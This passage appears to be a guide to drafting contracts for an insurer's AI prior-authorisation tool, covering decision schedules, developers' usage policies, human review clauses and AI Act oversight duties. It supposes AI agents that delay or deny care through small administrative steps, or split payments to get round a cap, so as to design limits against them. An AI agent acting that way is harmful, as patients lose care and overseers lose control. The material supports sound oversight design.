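The parties can agree to switch off an automatic denial only if someone notices before signing that the software has one. They are most likely to notice while drawing up the decision schedule, because they have to go through every step that can change what happens to the affected person. A general promise that "a human makes every final decision" doesn't settle which steps are decisions, so the parties may discover that they disagree only after a patient has gone without treatment.

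### Mapping the workflow

The insurer should start with the software, not its procedure manual. Each prior-authorisation request has a status in the system, such as "received", "awaiting records", "approved" or "closed", and every change of status is a candidate for the schedule. The supplier can export the full list of statuses, along with the people and programs that have permission to change them. Clinicians and clerks who handle requests every day should then review the list, since they may know things that no manual records, such as that a request "awaiting records" closes by itself after two weeks.

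The system might take steps that do not appear in the status list, such as sorting requests into a queue, showing a clinician one document before another, or choosing the standard letter that tells the patient what to do next. The drafters can find these steps by following a few real requests from arrival to appeal, including one that went badly.

For each step, they should ask whether it could reduce or delay the care the patient's doctor requested. A step that could do either needs its own row, even if nobody in the organisation calls it a decision. Harmless steps, such as sending the doctor a receipt, can share a row.

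### Four levels of permission

The drafters then give the AI one of four levels of permission for each step:

- Decide: the AI's output takes effect although no person has looked at it.
- Recommend: the AI may indicate which outcome it favours, but nothing takes effect until a person in a named role has decided.
- Retrieve: the AI may find, copy, translate or summarise material. It may not score, rank, predict or draw a conclusion about the outcome.
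- No AI: the person decides without any output from the AI on the question.

The line between Retrieve and Recommend is the hardest to maintain. One test is whether somebody who saw only the AI's output could guess which outcome it points towards. A red border around a request fails that test, and so does a "deny" box that the software has already ticked. A denial letter placed in the file before the clinician has decided also fails, even if nothing in the file is labelled a recommendation. An accurate summary may point towards a denial too, if the patient has not tried any cheaper treatment, but then the reader is responding to the facts and not to a judgement added by the software.

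The "no AI" category also needs careful definition. A clinician hearing an appeal may never open the tool but still find its earlier summary at the top of the file. Unless the system hides that summary, the AI is still informing the decision.

Each exception should appear in the same row as its rule and have a trigger that staff or software can detect. For example, "requests that the doctor has marked urgent" is better than "urgent cases", which people could argue over. Exceptions should only reduce the AI's permission. Increasing it should require a dated amendment to the schedule, approved by a named person from each party. Otherwise, a manager with a backlog could move denials from Recommend to Decide on a settings page.

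The schedule also needs a rule for unlisted steps, because suppliers add features through updates. The strict rule classes any unlisted step as No AI until the parties add it. A softer rule classes unlisted steps as Retrieve, which lets harmless features through but leads to some argument about what counts as a summary.

### The eleven areas on Anthropic's list

The insurer can check its rows against lists that developers have published. It may have to, since it can lose access to the model if it breaches the developer's usage policy. The more detailed of the two leading lists comes from Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, five weeks after the company announced it, according to Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026).

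The policy names eleven high-risk areas: legal matters, medical care, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits and services, and legal status and adjudication. The insurance entry includes "a coverage, prior-authorization, or medical-necessity determination", which describes the hypothetical insurer's tool exactly. The employment entry covers hiring and also setting shifts, hours and pay.

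The duties begin when someone uses the model to provide a recommendation in one of these areas, even if the customer's staff make the final decision. A qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must review it before anyone gives it as advice or uses it to implement a decision. The affected person must also be told that AI produced it, though the customer need not name the model.

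The policy used to be narrower. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) listed seven broad categories and required professional review of advice, recommendations or "subjective decisions" that went to consumers or concerned an individual. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) then announced that, from 15 September 2025, the requirements would apply only to consumer-facing outputs, and not to dealings between businesses. The insurer's tool shows its output to the insurer's own clinicians, so a supplier could have argued that the requirements no longer covered it. The supplier can't argue this under the current text, which applies to anyone who uses the products to make a high-risk recommendation.

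Anthropic called the 2025 change a clarification. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* quotes the company describing the 2026 changes to the high-risk requirements the same way, although the two moved the boundary in opposite directions. If a contract had said only "the supplier shall comply with the developer's usage policy", its limits would have changed both times without anyone at the insurer agreeing. The insurer's schedule should therefore state its limits in full, not by reference.

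Anthropic excludes some supporting work from the requirements. Without the mandatory review, customers may use the model to give general information, explain a decision that a qualified person has already made, or carry out a decision that a person has already made. The exclusions also cover fixed rules and formulas, provided that the model "exercises no judgment about the individual".

Another exclusion covers internal drafting, summarising and analysis that is "not the ultimate High-risk AI Recommendation delivered". Because of the word "ultimate", a supplier could argue that a page of reasoning ending with "criteria not met" is internal analysis, and that the real recommendation is whatever the clinician types afterwards. The insurer shouldn't accept this reading, and can avoid the dispute by placing any output that contains a conclusion under Recommend.

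Physical equipment has separate rules, since nobody can review each movement of a machine before it happens. These rules apply where hardware acts on the model's output without a person's approval and could injure someone, such as by driving through a shared space or adjusting a drug dose. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state when that person intervenes or the connection to Anthropic's service fails. The equipment itself, or a controller that works independently of the model, must enforce limits on speed, force, dose and the like.

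A hospital buying an AI-controlled infusion pump would need rows the insurer doesn't, covering who watches the pump, how that person stops it, what it does when the connection drops, and the maximum dose it enforces. Marks & Clerk add that users must comply with Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, so the hospital should ask for a copy before it signs.

### OpenAI's change from "decisions" to "actions"

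OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) had a much shorter provision, which prohibited "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review" and listed thirteen areas, including insurance, employment, credit, medicine and migration. It did not explain what made a decision high-stakes.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, replaced "decisions" with "actions". The new term covers decisions, transactions, submissions and similar steps that materially affect someone's rights, safety, access to essential services or other important interests. The list of areas is nearly unchanged, but the words "in areas such as" now introduce it, so a customer can no longer argue that its use is allowed merely because its field is not listed.

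The new wording matters most for AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out a series of steps such as filling in forms, sending messages or making payments. Suppose a charity uses an agent to apply for housing support on behalf of tenants. The agent enters the wrong income for one tenant and submits the form, and the public agency rejects her application. Under the 2025 wording, the charity could say that only the public agency had made a decision. Under the 2026 wording, submitting the form is a step that materially affects the tenant, and a person should have reviewed it before the agent sent it.

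The 2025 version of a related provision prohibited the "provision" of tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional was involved. The current version prohibits building or offering AI tools that give others such advice without that involvement. A supplier of a medical advice product can therefore break the rule by selling it, even if no hospital has used it yet.

OpenAI's provision on high-stakes actions is broader than Anthropic's list but much less precise. It does not specify who must do the human review or what it must involve, and it does not require anyone to tell the affected person. Customers who want these requirements have to write them into their own contracts.

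### Choosing the verbs

A prohibition on "making" a decision covers only the final act. Anthropic's 2024 rules on criminal justice barred using its models to "make determinations" on matters such as parole and sentencing. A parole board could have agreed with a software recommendation and maintained that the board had made the determination. The current rules bar using the products to "make or suggest decisions in law enforcement or criminal justice processes", from the decision to investigate through to early release. A recommendation alone now breaks the rule, though police and courts may still use the models for legal research.

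This ban could affect an insurer's anti-fraud work. Software that flags a doctor's odd invoice for the insurer's own auditors is probably not making a suggestion in a law enforcement process, but it arguably is if it recommends that the insurer report the doctor to the police. The insurer could list referral to the police as "No AI" and keep the auditors' work in a separate row.

The contract should list ranking and scoring separately because neither looks like a suggestion. Anthropic's entries on housing, employment and education mention ranking, and its entry on credit includes producing a score that a lender uses, much as the CJEU treated SCHUFA's score as a decision. The insurance entry mentions neither. A supplier could argue that a "likelihood of medical necessity" of 12 out of 100 is a measurement and determines nothing. The insurer's contract should define a recommendation to include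 any score, rank, flag or prediction about the outcome.

One argument for narrower verbs is that a recommendation with reasons may draw a clinician's attention to something she would have missed, and a ban on all suggestions would prevent that. Very broad wording can prohibit nearly everything. OpenAI's terms for individual users, which are separate from its usage policies, forbid using output about someone for any purpose that could have "a legal or material impact" on them. A clinician who relied on even a neutral summary would break that rule. The same wording in the contract for the insurer's tool would defeat the purpose of buying it. OpenAI's terms still matter, because a clinician who pastes a patient's notes into her personal account is using the service under them. The schedule should name the approved tool and say that staff may not use any other for the listed steps.

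### Favourable outcomes

Anthropic's policy lifts the review requirement for some recommendations that are "wholly favorable" to the individual. The exemption covers paying an insurance claim, approving coverage or prior authorisation for care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service or programme, and granting or continuing a public benefit or service. It applies only where the law permits. A partial approval, a reduced amount or an approval with conditions does not qualify.

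The insurer's 15,000 monthly approvals qualify for the exemption if each one grants everything the doctor ordered, and the better reading of SB 1120 is that California permits them too. The exemption removes only the requirement for human review. On a plain reading, the insurer must still tell those patients that AI was involved. It can do so with a sentence in the approval letter.

If the supplier had built the tool on an OpenAI model, the answer would be less certain. An approval affects a patient's access to treatment, and OpenAI's policy has no exemption for favourable outcomes. The supplier could reply that the policy lists this restriction among uses that interfere with people's rights or their access to critical services, and that an approval does neither. That argument is reasonable, but relying on it would be risky. If it failed, clinicians would have to review 15,000 approvals a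 month, which at two minutes each would take 500 hours, the work of about three full-time clinicians. OpenAI can grant exceptions case by case, so the insurer should ask the supplier to obtain a written answer before signing.

The main argument for treating approvals and denials differently is that a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment. Clinicians have limited time, and it does more good spent on the 5,000 adverse recommendations than spread over all 20,000 requests.

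Favourable decisions can still do harm. A drug may be dangerous for the patient, and a borrower may not be able to repay a loan. Anthropic's exemption for prior authorisation addresses this by requiring that a clinician has ordered the care, so one professional has already considered it. Loans, jobs, tenancies and university places are not on the exempt list. The policy gives no reason, but a job or flat that goes to one applicant is lost to another, and a large loan can ruin the borrower.

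Automatic approvals can also disadvantage the people who don't get them. Suppose the tool reads typed English records well and handwritten or Spanish ones badly. Patients of large hospitals would get an answer within seconds, while patients of small clinics would wait days for a clinician, even though nobody had denied their requests. An outcome-based exemption doesn't prevent this. The contract could require the supplier to report which requests the tool passes to a person and why, so the insurer can see whether one group always waits longer.

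### Named decisions and general standards

A programmer can configure the software around a named decision, such as "ending cover for a hospital stay", and a clerk can recognise it. A general standard, such as "any step that materially affects the patient", covers cases that nobody foresaw, but people usually apply it after the event, when each party has a reason to read it in its own favour.

The two developers' policies may differ on whether they cover a bank's use of AI to recommend closing customers' current accounts. Anthropic's entry on credit covers closing a loan or credit line, but a current account is neither, so this use is not clearly on the list. Under OpenAI's policy, losing an account could easily count as a material effect in the area of financial activities, but the policy has no list of examples, so the bank's staff would have to judge materiality themselves.

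It seems best to use named rows for every decision the drafters can identify and a general standard only for the rest. The insurer's fallback rule for unlisted steps covers the rest in this way. If the contract also contains a general standard, it should say that the standard can add to the limits in the named rows but never relax them. Otherwise, a supplier could argue that cutting twelve sessions to eleven is not "material" and so needs no clinician.

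Any use that the developer's policy bans outright should be a "No AI" row if it is relevant to the customer's work. Anthropic, for example, prohibits systems that infer people's emotions except for medical or safety reasons. An employer whose interview software rates candidates' enthusiasm from video would break that rule even if a recruiter carefully reviewed the ratings. Some defence uses need the developer's approval or special terms, which raises the question of whose limits prevail.

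### Agents and small steps

An agent can deprive a patient of care through administrative steps, none of which looks like a denial. For example, an insurer's agent might ask a doctor for records missing from a scan request and start a timer. When the doctor doesn't reply, the agent marks the request "incomplete" and later closes it, so the patient doesn't get her scan.

OpenAI's wording would probably cover the closure, which materially affects the patient. It less clearly covers three separate messages that each asked for one more document and together delayed the answer by a month, because the policy refers to steps that have a material effect and does not specify whether several steps count together. Anthropic makes customers responsible for what their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems, but its high-risk requirements still apply only when there is a recommendation,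 and a month of delay might not include one.

The insurer can close this gap in its own contract with a clause that treats a series of steps as an adverse decision if together they refuse, reduce or delay care, even if no single step does. The clause helps in a dispute, but technical limits take effect sooner. The agent's account should have no permission to set a request to "denied" or "closed". The schedule can cap the number of messages the agent may send about one request and the total time it may add. The system should also show clinicians all the agent's steps for a request on one page, because a delay made up of many small steps is hard to see in a long log.

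If an AI agent may pay claims of up to $10,000 without human approval, the limit should apply to the total paid on each claim, not to each payment. Otherwise the agent could pay a $50,000 claim in five instalments of $10,000.

Developers' guidance on agents mostly addresses unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026), a help page from March that predates the current policy, gives examples of barred conduct such as unauthorised payment processing and using someone's stored credentials to alter their account without permission. An agent that closes incomplete requests on the insurer's instructions is fully authorised, but that authorisation does not help the patient. The insurer can still learn from this guidance that the schedule should also serve as the agent's list of authorised actions, with everything else blocked.

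### Wording that fails in use

The phrase "solely automated" is common in European contracts because it comes from Article 22 of the GDPR, but it makes a weak prohibition. If the tool "shall not make solely automated denials", the supplier can comply by adding a confirmation button. The phrase "without human review" has the same problem if the contract doesn't describe the review. A better clause states what the software cannot do: "The tool must not record, send or schedule an adverse decision. Only a licensed clinician, logged in under her own name, may do so." The parties can test that clause before launch by trying to make the tool break it.

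The schedule needs a column for what happens if nobody acts, because denials that take effect when nobody responds in time usually come from a setting rather than a contract clause. If a clinician has not reached a request by the deadline, the insurer can reasonably either keep it open and alert a senior person or approve it automatically. Keeping it open protects the insurer from paying for unsuitable care, but a request left open for weeks delays the patient's care. Automatic approval gives the insurer a strong reason to employ enough clinicians, but it will cost money in months when they fall behind, and an insurer might fairly worry that doctors would learn to send doubtful requests at the busiest times.

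Ranking software can reject applicants before any person has looked at their applications. Suppose the insurer advertises for clinicians and receives 800 applications. Its software ranks them and a recruiter carefully reads the top 50, so the software alone has rejected the other 750. A contract that requires human review of "all rejections" doesn't help if the system records those 750 as "not progressed". The contract can treat a cut-off as an adverse decision about everyone below it, so that a person must open each application before the employer turns it down. If that is too much work, the employer could replace the ranking with published minimum requirements, such as a current licence, that applicants can check for themselves.

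### A schedule for the insurer

The sample table below assumes that the insurer's supplier built the tool on an Anthropic model. The contract would add beneath the table that any step not listed is classed as "No AI", and that letters about decisions involving a recommendation must mention the use of AI.

| Step | AI's level | Limits and exceptions | If nobody acts in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the patient's policy is in force on the treatment date | Decide if it is; Recommend if it appears not to be | The tool compares dates and policy numbers only. A membership clerk confirms every apparent lapse | No refusal goes out; the system alerts a supervisor |
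| Find and summarise the medical record | Retrieve | The summary links each statement to a page. No score or conclusion | The clinician works from the full record |
| Order the clinicians' queue | Decide | The tool may move up requests that the doctor has marked urgent. All others stay in order of arrival | Order of arrival applies |
| Ask the doctor for missing records | Decide | One message per request. A clerk must approve any further message. The deadline keeps running | The request goes to a clinician with the records available |
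| Approve everything the doctor requested (about 15,000 a month) | Decide | Not if the doctor changed the request after a message from the tool | The request goes to a clinician |
| Deny, reduce, delay or attach a condition (about 5,000 a month) | Recommend | A licensed clinician decides. The tool shows its reasons and the pages behind them, and drafts no letter until she has decided | The system alerts the medical director one working day before the deadline. If it still passes, the system approves the request |
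| End or shorten treatment already under way | Retrieve | A licensed clinician decides. The tool may not predict how long the patient will need care | Cover continues |
| Decide an appeal | No AI | A clinician who did not take the original decision. The system hides the tool's summary and recommendation | The system alerts the medical director |

The row on treatment already under way is stricter than the row on new requests because a patient partway through rehabilitation has more to lose from an interruption. The software's obvious use there would be to predict her length of stay, and it is easy to mistake that prediction for a finding about her. The insurer might reasonably relax this row after a year if its clinicians wanted a recommendation.

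With an OpenAI model, the insurer would need OpenAI's written confirmation to keep the approval row at Decide, and probably also the rows for the queue and the messages to doctors. If OpenAI refused, the insurer would have to move those rows to Recommend and pay for the extra reviewers.

### Testing the schedule on awkward cases

A doctor requests twelve sessions of physiotherapy, and the tool finds support in the record for six. Under the schedule this counts as a reduction, so a clinician must decide. That protects the patient's claim to the full twelve, but she has to wait for sessions nobody disputes. The insurer might want the tool to approve six immediately and leave the other six open. Under Anthropic's policy a partial approval is not wholly favourable, and calling it provisional may not change this. A cautious solution is to put such requests at the front of the clinicians' queue,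 which would require an addition to the queue row.

A harder case arises when the tool influences the request before the doctor submits it. While she fills in the online form, the tool displays a message that six sessions would be approved immediately. She is busy and changes twelve to six. The tool then approves everything she requested, and the insurer's statistics show a full approval in seconds. The approval row includes an exception for this reason, but it works only if the system saves the doctor's first entry. The contract should require the system to save that entry and should count the message as a recommendation to reduce care.

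Missing records raise a different problem. If the agent sends its one permitted message while the doctor's office is closed for a holiday, the treatment request goes to a clinician with an incomplete file. The schedule handles this case because nothing closes automatically. But the one-message limit doesn't restrict what the agent can ask for. To be thorough, the agent could request forty documents at once, and a small clinic might give up. The row also needs to limit the agent to asking for documents that the insurer's coverage rule for that treatment requires.

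Applying a fixed rule can take judgement when the facts are in free text. Suppose the insurer covers a spinal scan after six weeks of physiotherapy. The supplier says that the tool only applies this rule, which would put it within Anthropic's exclusion for fixed rules and exempt it from human review. But the patient's notes read "did the exercises at home, on and off, since March". Deciding whether that amounts to six weeks takes judgement, so the exclusion doesn't apply. The insurer's schedule gives the right result without anyone settling this point, because it assigns levels by outcome, not method. The tool may approve the scan if it accepts the home exercises; otherwise a clinician has to read the notes and decide.

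## Writing the human review clause

Several rows of the insurer's decision schedule contain the words "a licensed clinician decides". Those words alone would allow a dermatologist to refuse a spinal scan after reading one line on a screen, without recording her reasons. The review clause has to specify who the reviewer is, what she reads, when and for how long, whether she can overrule the tool, and what she records. The insurer can spend more or less on each element, but one weak element can make the others ineffective.

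### Who may review

> Only a physician, or another health professional with a current licence and competence in the condition at issue, may decide an adverse recommendation. No one may review before completing the training in the annex.

California's SB 1120 already requires most of this for denials based on medical necessity, so the insurer's main choice is whether to use specialist or generalist reviewers. Adverse recommendations may concern anything from physiotherapy to cancer drugs. If only a specialist may decide each one, patients with rare conditions will wait for the one qualified reviewer. One compromise is to let any clinician on the team approve a request, but refuse it only if it falls in a field listed next to their name.

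Some insurers will want a nurse to review cases first, with power to approve but not to refuse. That saves physicians' time on the easy approvals. Two people then read every case the nurse refers to a physician, but the physician knows that both the tool and a colleague have declined to approve it, which is a stronger hint to refuse than the tool's recommendation alone.

The insurer can teach reviewers its coverage rules, but only the supplier knows where the tool tends to go wrong. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) include training for users, where applicable, among the supplier's measures for reducing risk. The clauses also require the supplier's instructions to describe known circumstances that affect accuracy and, when appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. If the tool often misses handwritten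 notes, a clinician should know this before she believes the statement "no record of physiotherapy". Training before the first review won't cover later versions of the tool, so the supplier should send reviewers a short notice whenever an update changes what the tool gets wrong.

### What the reviewer must see

> Before deciding, the reviewer must open the treating doctor's request, the clinical notes and the coverage rule the tool applied. The tool must link each reason it gives to the source page and list every document it could not read.

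The list of unread documents matters because a summary doesn't show what it omits. If the tool never received a scanned letter about a failed course of physiotherapy, its recommendation could be wrong even if every link to the other pages is correct.

The insurer can name the documents a reviewing clinician must read, which makes compliance easy to check, and add that the clinician may read anything else in the file and telephone the treating doctor. A clause requiring review of "all relevant information" would cover unusual files, such as one containing a second specialist's opinion, but nobody could check whether the clinician had complied.

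It is debatable whether the reviewer should see the recommendation before the notes. If she sees it first, she may read the notes looking for support for it. If the supplier hides it until she has entered a provisional view, the insurer has a better claim that the judgement was hers. But every review then takes longer, and she misses any warning that would have sent her to the right page early. It seems sensible to hide the recommendation where a wrong refusal does the most harm, for example in cancer treatment, and show it from the start elsewhere. The supplier has to build this feature, so the insurer must ask for it before signing.

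### Before the decision, after it, or by sample

> No refusal, reduction, delay or condition takes effect until a reviewer has decided.

Human review after the decision suits cases where waiting does more damage than a mistake and somebody can quickly undo the mistake. The usual example is a bank that blocks a card on suspicion of fraud. The clause then needs a deadline, say one hour, for a person to review each block, and a promise to compensate for any loss from a wrong one. Later review does not suit prior authorisation of medical treatment, because a patient who is refused may give up or pay for the treatment herself, and reversing the refusal a week later doesn't restore a cancelled operating slot. In the UK, later review also would not count as human involvement in taking the decision.

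Sampling means a person checks some decisions and lets the rest stand. It can't protect anyone whose case falls outside the sample, so it is wrong for adverse decisions but reasonable for the 15,000 monthly approvals. Reviewing 1 percent of those approvals, or 150 cases, at 12 minutes each takes 30 hours, about a quarter of one clinician's month.

A random sample of that size can easily miss rare errors. If one approval in a hundred were unsafe, the month's sample would have about a 22 percent chance of containing none of them. The insurer would do better to draw most of the sample from approvals that could hurt someone, such as those for drugs with dangerous interactions, and the rest at random.

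### Time per case and the number of clinicians

Suppose a proper review of an adverse recommendation takes 12 minutes on average. Reviewing the 5,000 such cases a month would then take 1,000 hours. A full-time clinician works about 160 hours a month and might have 125 of them for reviewing after leave, training and meetings.

| Cases a month | Minutes each | Hours needed | Clinicians at 125 hours |
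|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (all adverse recommendations) | 12 | 1,000 | 8 |
| 5,000 | 6 | 500 | 4 |
| 6,000 (adverse cases rise by a fifth) | 12 | 1,200 | 10, rounded up from 9.6 |
| 20,000 (every request) | 12 | 4,000 | 32 |

An insurer that hires four clinicians instead of eight limits each case to 6 minutes, whatever its contract promises about careful review. Eight clinicians are enough only if a case takes 12 minutes, which is an assumption. At 15 minutes the insurer would need ten, so it should time its own clinicians on a few hundred real files before it commits to a figure.

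> The customer must give reviewers at least 12 minutes per adverse recommendation, averaged over each week, and must not assign any reviewer more than 35 cases in a day.

The average lets review times vary between cases. If 60 percent of cases took 6 minutes and the other 40 percent took 21, the average would still be 12. A fixed minimum for each case, enforced by a button that stays grey until the time is up, is simpler to verify, but clinicians would soon learn to open a file and do something else while they waited. The daily cap is needed because an average alone would let clinicians rush through cases on a busy day after a quiet week. At 12 minutes a case, the cap of 35 cases would take seven hours of continuous reviewing, so it is meant as a limit for unusually busy days, not a target.

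Lawyers for the customer will probably prefer "sufficient time" to a specific number of minutes, because a customer that promises 12 minutes and delivers 10 gives the supplier an argument for refusing to pay after an accident. But nobody can tell when a customer has breached "sufficient time", including the customer's own managers when they set next year's budget. A customer, such as an insurer, that can't accept a number in the contract could put it in a staffing policy and promise the supplier to keep and follow such a policy.

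The schedule already gives the insurer a reason to hire enough clinicians, because an adverse case is approved if nobody reviews it by its deadline. At 12 minutes a case, four clinicians would finish 2,500 cases a month and the other 2,500 would be approved by default. If a clinician costs the insurer $20,000 a month, hiring four more would cost $32 for each of those remaining cases, and few treatments that need prior authorisation are that cheap. The contract needs the minimum review time as well as the default approval, because if managers could cut reviews to 6 minutes, the same four clinicians would clear all 5,000 cases by their deadlines and the insurer would have no reason to hire more.

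### When volume rises

The number of adverse cases can grow because more patients ask for treatment or because the tool becomes stricter. If the tool still flags a quarter of requests, a winter month with 24,000 requests produces 6,000 adverse recommendations. An ordinary month with 20,000 requests produces the same number if an update makes the tool flag 30 percent. In either case, eight clinicians would be down to 10 minutes per case.

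> If there are more adverse recommendations than the reviewers can decide at the agreed time per case, the customer must add trained reviewers, approve the excess cases, or suspend the authorisation requirement for listed treatments. The customer must not shorten reviews or confirm cases in batches. If a change to the tool caused the excess, the supplier must reverse the change or pay for the additional reviewers.

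Insurers are most likely to overlook the option of suspending the authorisation requirement. If clinicians overturn most of the tool's denials for an inexpensive test, requiring authorisation achieves little, and dropping it for a month frees time for harder cases. The parties need to agree the list of such tests before the January rush, when it will be hard to negotiate calmly.

A supplier that builds on another company's model may object that it can't reverse the developer's changes. Because of this, it has good reason to test each new model version on a set of the insurer's old requests before switching over, and to warn the insurer if the share of adverse recommendations changes. But the objection doesn't justify making the insurer bear the whole cost of an update it did not ask for.

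### Authority to disagree

> The reviewer may approve any request in full without anyone's consent. Overruling the tool must take no more steps than agreeing with it. The customer must not use a reviewer's rate of agreement with the tool to set her pay or targets.

The middle sentence places a duty on the supplier, who designs the screen. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing opens a form with nine fields, the clinician has formal authority to disagree but must do extra work each time she uses it.

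An insurer may reasonably want a second signature before it pays $300,000 for a course of treatment, to protect against error and fraud. But if only approvals need a second signature, refusal becomes the easy option for the most expensive patients, who are often the sickest. Requiring one for refusals of the same value removes the imbalance, but means reading more files twice.

Some will also object to the ban on agreement targets because a manager has to be able to find out why a clinician overrules the tool in 60 percent of cases. The clinician might be the only careful person on the team or might not understand the coverage rules. The wording above lets the manager use the rate to choose which files to reread, but the manager then has to judge the clinician on those files.

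### What the record must contain

> The system must save the tool's version and recommendation, the documents the reviewer opened, and the time and content of her decision. She must give a reason that refers to the patient's record, whether or not she agrees with the tool.

If the system asks for reasons only when a clinician overrules the tool, agreeing becomes quicker, and 98 percent of the insurer's adverse files may contain no evidence that anyone thought about them. Asking for a reason every time takes perhaps a minute per case. Over 5,000 cases that adds up to 83 hours, or two-thirds of one clinician's time, and the insurer must count that minute as part of the 12 minutes.

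Tick-boxes are faster than written reasons and produce better statistics, but they make it easy for a clinician to tick the same box every time. People also paste the same written reason into every file, but this is easy to spot when the text doesn't fit the case, such as a mention of physiotherapy in a request for a drug. The insurer's litigation lawyers may want fewer records because a patient's lawyer can demand them. Without records, however, the insurer would have only its own word that a clinician made the decision.

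The contract should state in a separate sentence that the insurer owns the review records, and it should require the supplier to export them in a form that ordinary software can open. GSA's March 2026 draft counted logs as government data, which the government owned. The final clause leaves metadata and logs out of its definition of data outputs, as Mondaq notes, so a drafter who copies that definition into a private contract could leave the insurer without a clear right to the evidence of its own reviews.

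### What the supplier can do and what only the customer can do

The supplier can provide a screen, a log, an explanation and a stop function, but it can't make a clinician read what the system shows, and it doesn't decide how many clinicians there are. The EU's AI Act reflects this by giving different duties to the "provider" (here the supplier) and the "deployer" (here the customer).

Article 14 of the Act applies mainly to the provider, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Paragraph 3 allows the provider to build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources, so it sets no minimum time or staffing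 level.

Article 7 of the EU model clauses closely follows the wording of Article 14 of the AI Act. Its third paragraph refers to "either one or both of the following types of measures" but ends without listing them. The next paragraph requires the supplier to embed appropriate measures in the system, which roughly matches the first type in the Act, but no paragraph describes the second type. The drafters most likely copied the sentence from Article 14(3) without the list that follows it.

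| Subject | AI Act as adopted in 2024 | EU model clauses for high-risk AI |
|---|---|---|
| A system that people can oversee | Provider, Article 14(1) | Supplier, Article 7 |
| Measures built into the system | Provider, Article 14(3)(a) | Supplier, Article 7 |
| Measures for the user to carry out | Provider identifies them, Article 14(3)(b) | Missing from Article 7. The instructions for use must describe "the human oversight measures referred to in article 7" |
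| Competent reviewers with authority and support | Deployer, Article 26(2) | Nothing |
| Keeping the system's logs | Deployer, at least six months for logs it controls, Article 26(6) | Supplier keeps the logs it controls for the length of the contract, then hands them over |

The reference to the instructions for use doesn't fill the gap, because it points back to an article that mentions only the supplier's measures. A public buyer that signs the clauses as they stand promises the supplier nothing about its own reviewers. Until Article 26 starts to apply to such tools in December 2027, a city that buys a benefits tool on these terms has no specific duty under the contract or the Act to train its reviewers. Article 26 will probably never impose that duty on a Californian insurer that borrows the wording, so the insurer should write it into the contract.

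Article 7 also requires measures that enable reviewers "to remain aware" of automation bias, but no supplier can ensure that they do. A warning banner would arguably satisfy this requirement, and clinicians would stop noticing it within a week. The insurer should replace the phrase with testable features, such as the hidden recommendation or a screen with no outcome already selected. Article 9 of the clauses is useful because it makes the supplier maintain the required features until the contract ends, so a later update can't quietly remove them.

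### Helping to explain a single decision

When a patient asks why the insurer refused her scan, the clinician can give their own reasons but may not know why the tool recommended refusal. Optional Article 14 of the model clauses (not Article 14 of the Act) requires the supplier, on first request, to help the buyer clearly explain the AI system's role in the decision. The supplier must also provide the information needed to explain a particular output and to let the affected person verify how the system produced it. The buyer may pass that information on to the affected person.

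Verifying a language model's output is hard because the model can give a different answer if given the same file again. The supplier can show how the original output came about only if it saved the input, the model version and the settings at the time. The insurer should therefore list these items in the logging duty as well.

The last paragraph of Article 14 extends the duty to source code, data sets and the justification for choosing a particular model. The insurer's supplier could not agree to that, because the developer holds the underlying model's code and training data. By contrast, GSA's June 2026 draft expressly exempted contractors from disclosing source code, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring. The patient would lose little without this material, because she needs to know which coverage rule the tool applied, which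 pages it relied on and what it flagged as missing. The insurer could accept the article's first two paragraphs and replace the third with a list of those three facts.

Cost is the remaining difficulty. Under the model clauses, the buyer owes no extra fee for such work unless the parties agree otherwise. If clinicians uphold 4,900 adverse recommendations a month and 5 percent of those patients ask, the supplier would face 245 requests a month, and it will want a limit on them or a fee. Having the tool save the three facts automatically with every recommendation would be better, because the insurer's staff could then answer most patients without calling the supplier.

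### Summaries of what the tool did

GSA's March 2026 draft was more specific than the European text about what a reviewer should be able to trace. If an AI system worked in intermediate steps, by reasoning, looking up documents or acting as an agent, it had to summarise those steps. The summary had to cover at least the decision points, any choice to send the question to a particular model and the reason for it, and the sources consulted, with direct links and relevant excerpts.

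Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) lists human oversight among the core requirements that the June revision left unchanged from March, including a summary from input to output that the government could audit. The final text is softer. MeriTalk reports that the system must provide "commercially reasonable means" of oversight, intervention and traceability, and that the summary covers the steps the system records, not the model's internal reasoning. The summary must be available on the user's screen, where there is one, and through an audit trail that other software can query.

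A duty to summarise recorded steps depends heavily on what the system records. If a tool logs only "request received" and "recommendation issued", a one-line summary can be complete. An insurer that borrows the final wording should list the steps the tool must record, and GSA's March list is a good starting point.

At a public session that GSA held in July 2026, commenters warned that summaries alone "may give a false sense of security" and preferred to see the unsummarised reasoning, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). Their concern is fair, since a summary can leave something out. But a clinician with 12 minutes can't read both the medical notes and pages of raw reasoning. The insurer can give clinicians the summary with its links and have the supplier store the full trace for investigators. Even the full trace is limited evidence, because the reasoning a model writes out may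 not match what produced its answer.

A supplier that integrates someone else's model may depend on the model's developer for information about changes and incidents, according to Legal 500. It can pass on only the traces the developer's service returns, so it should check that these are complete before promising the insurer full traces.

### The stop function

Article 7 of the model clauses requires that the people overseeing a system be able to halt it safely, by a stop button or something similar. A machine is usually safe when it stops moving, but halting prior authorisation is unsafe because patients are waiting.

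If the insurer stopped the whole tool, all 20,000 monthly requests would go to clinicians, who have 1,000 hours between them. They could give each request 3 minutes, or give a quarter of the requests 12 minutes and let the rest miss their deadlines. A medical director who knows this will hesitate to stop the tool.

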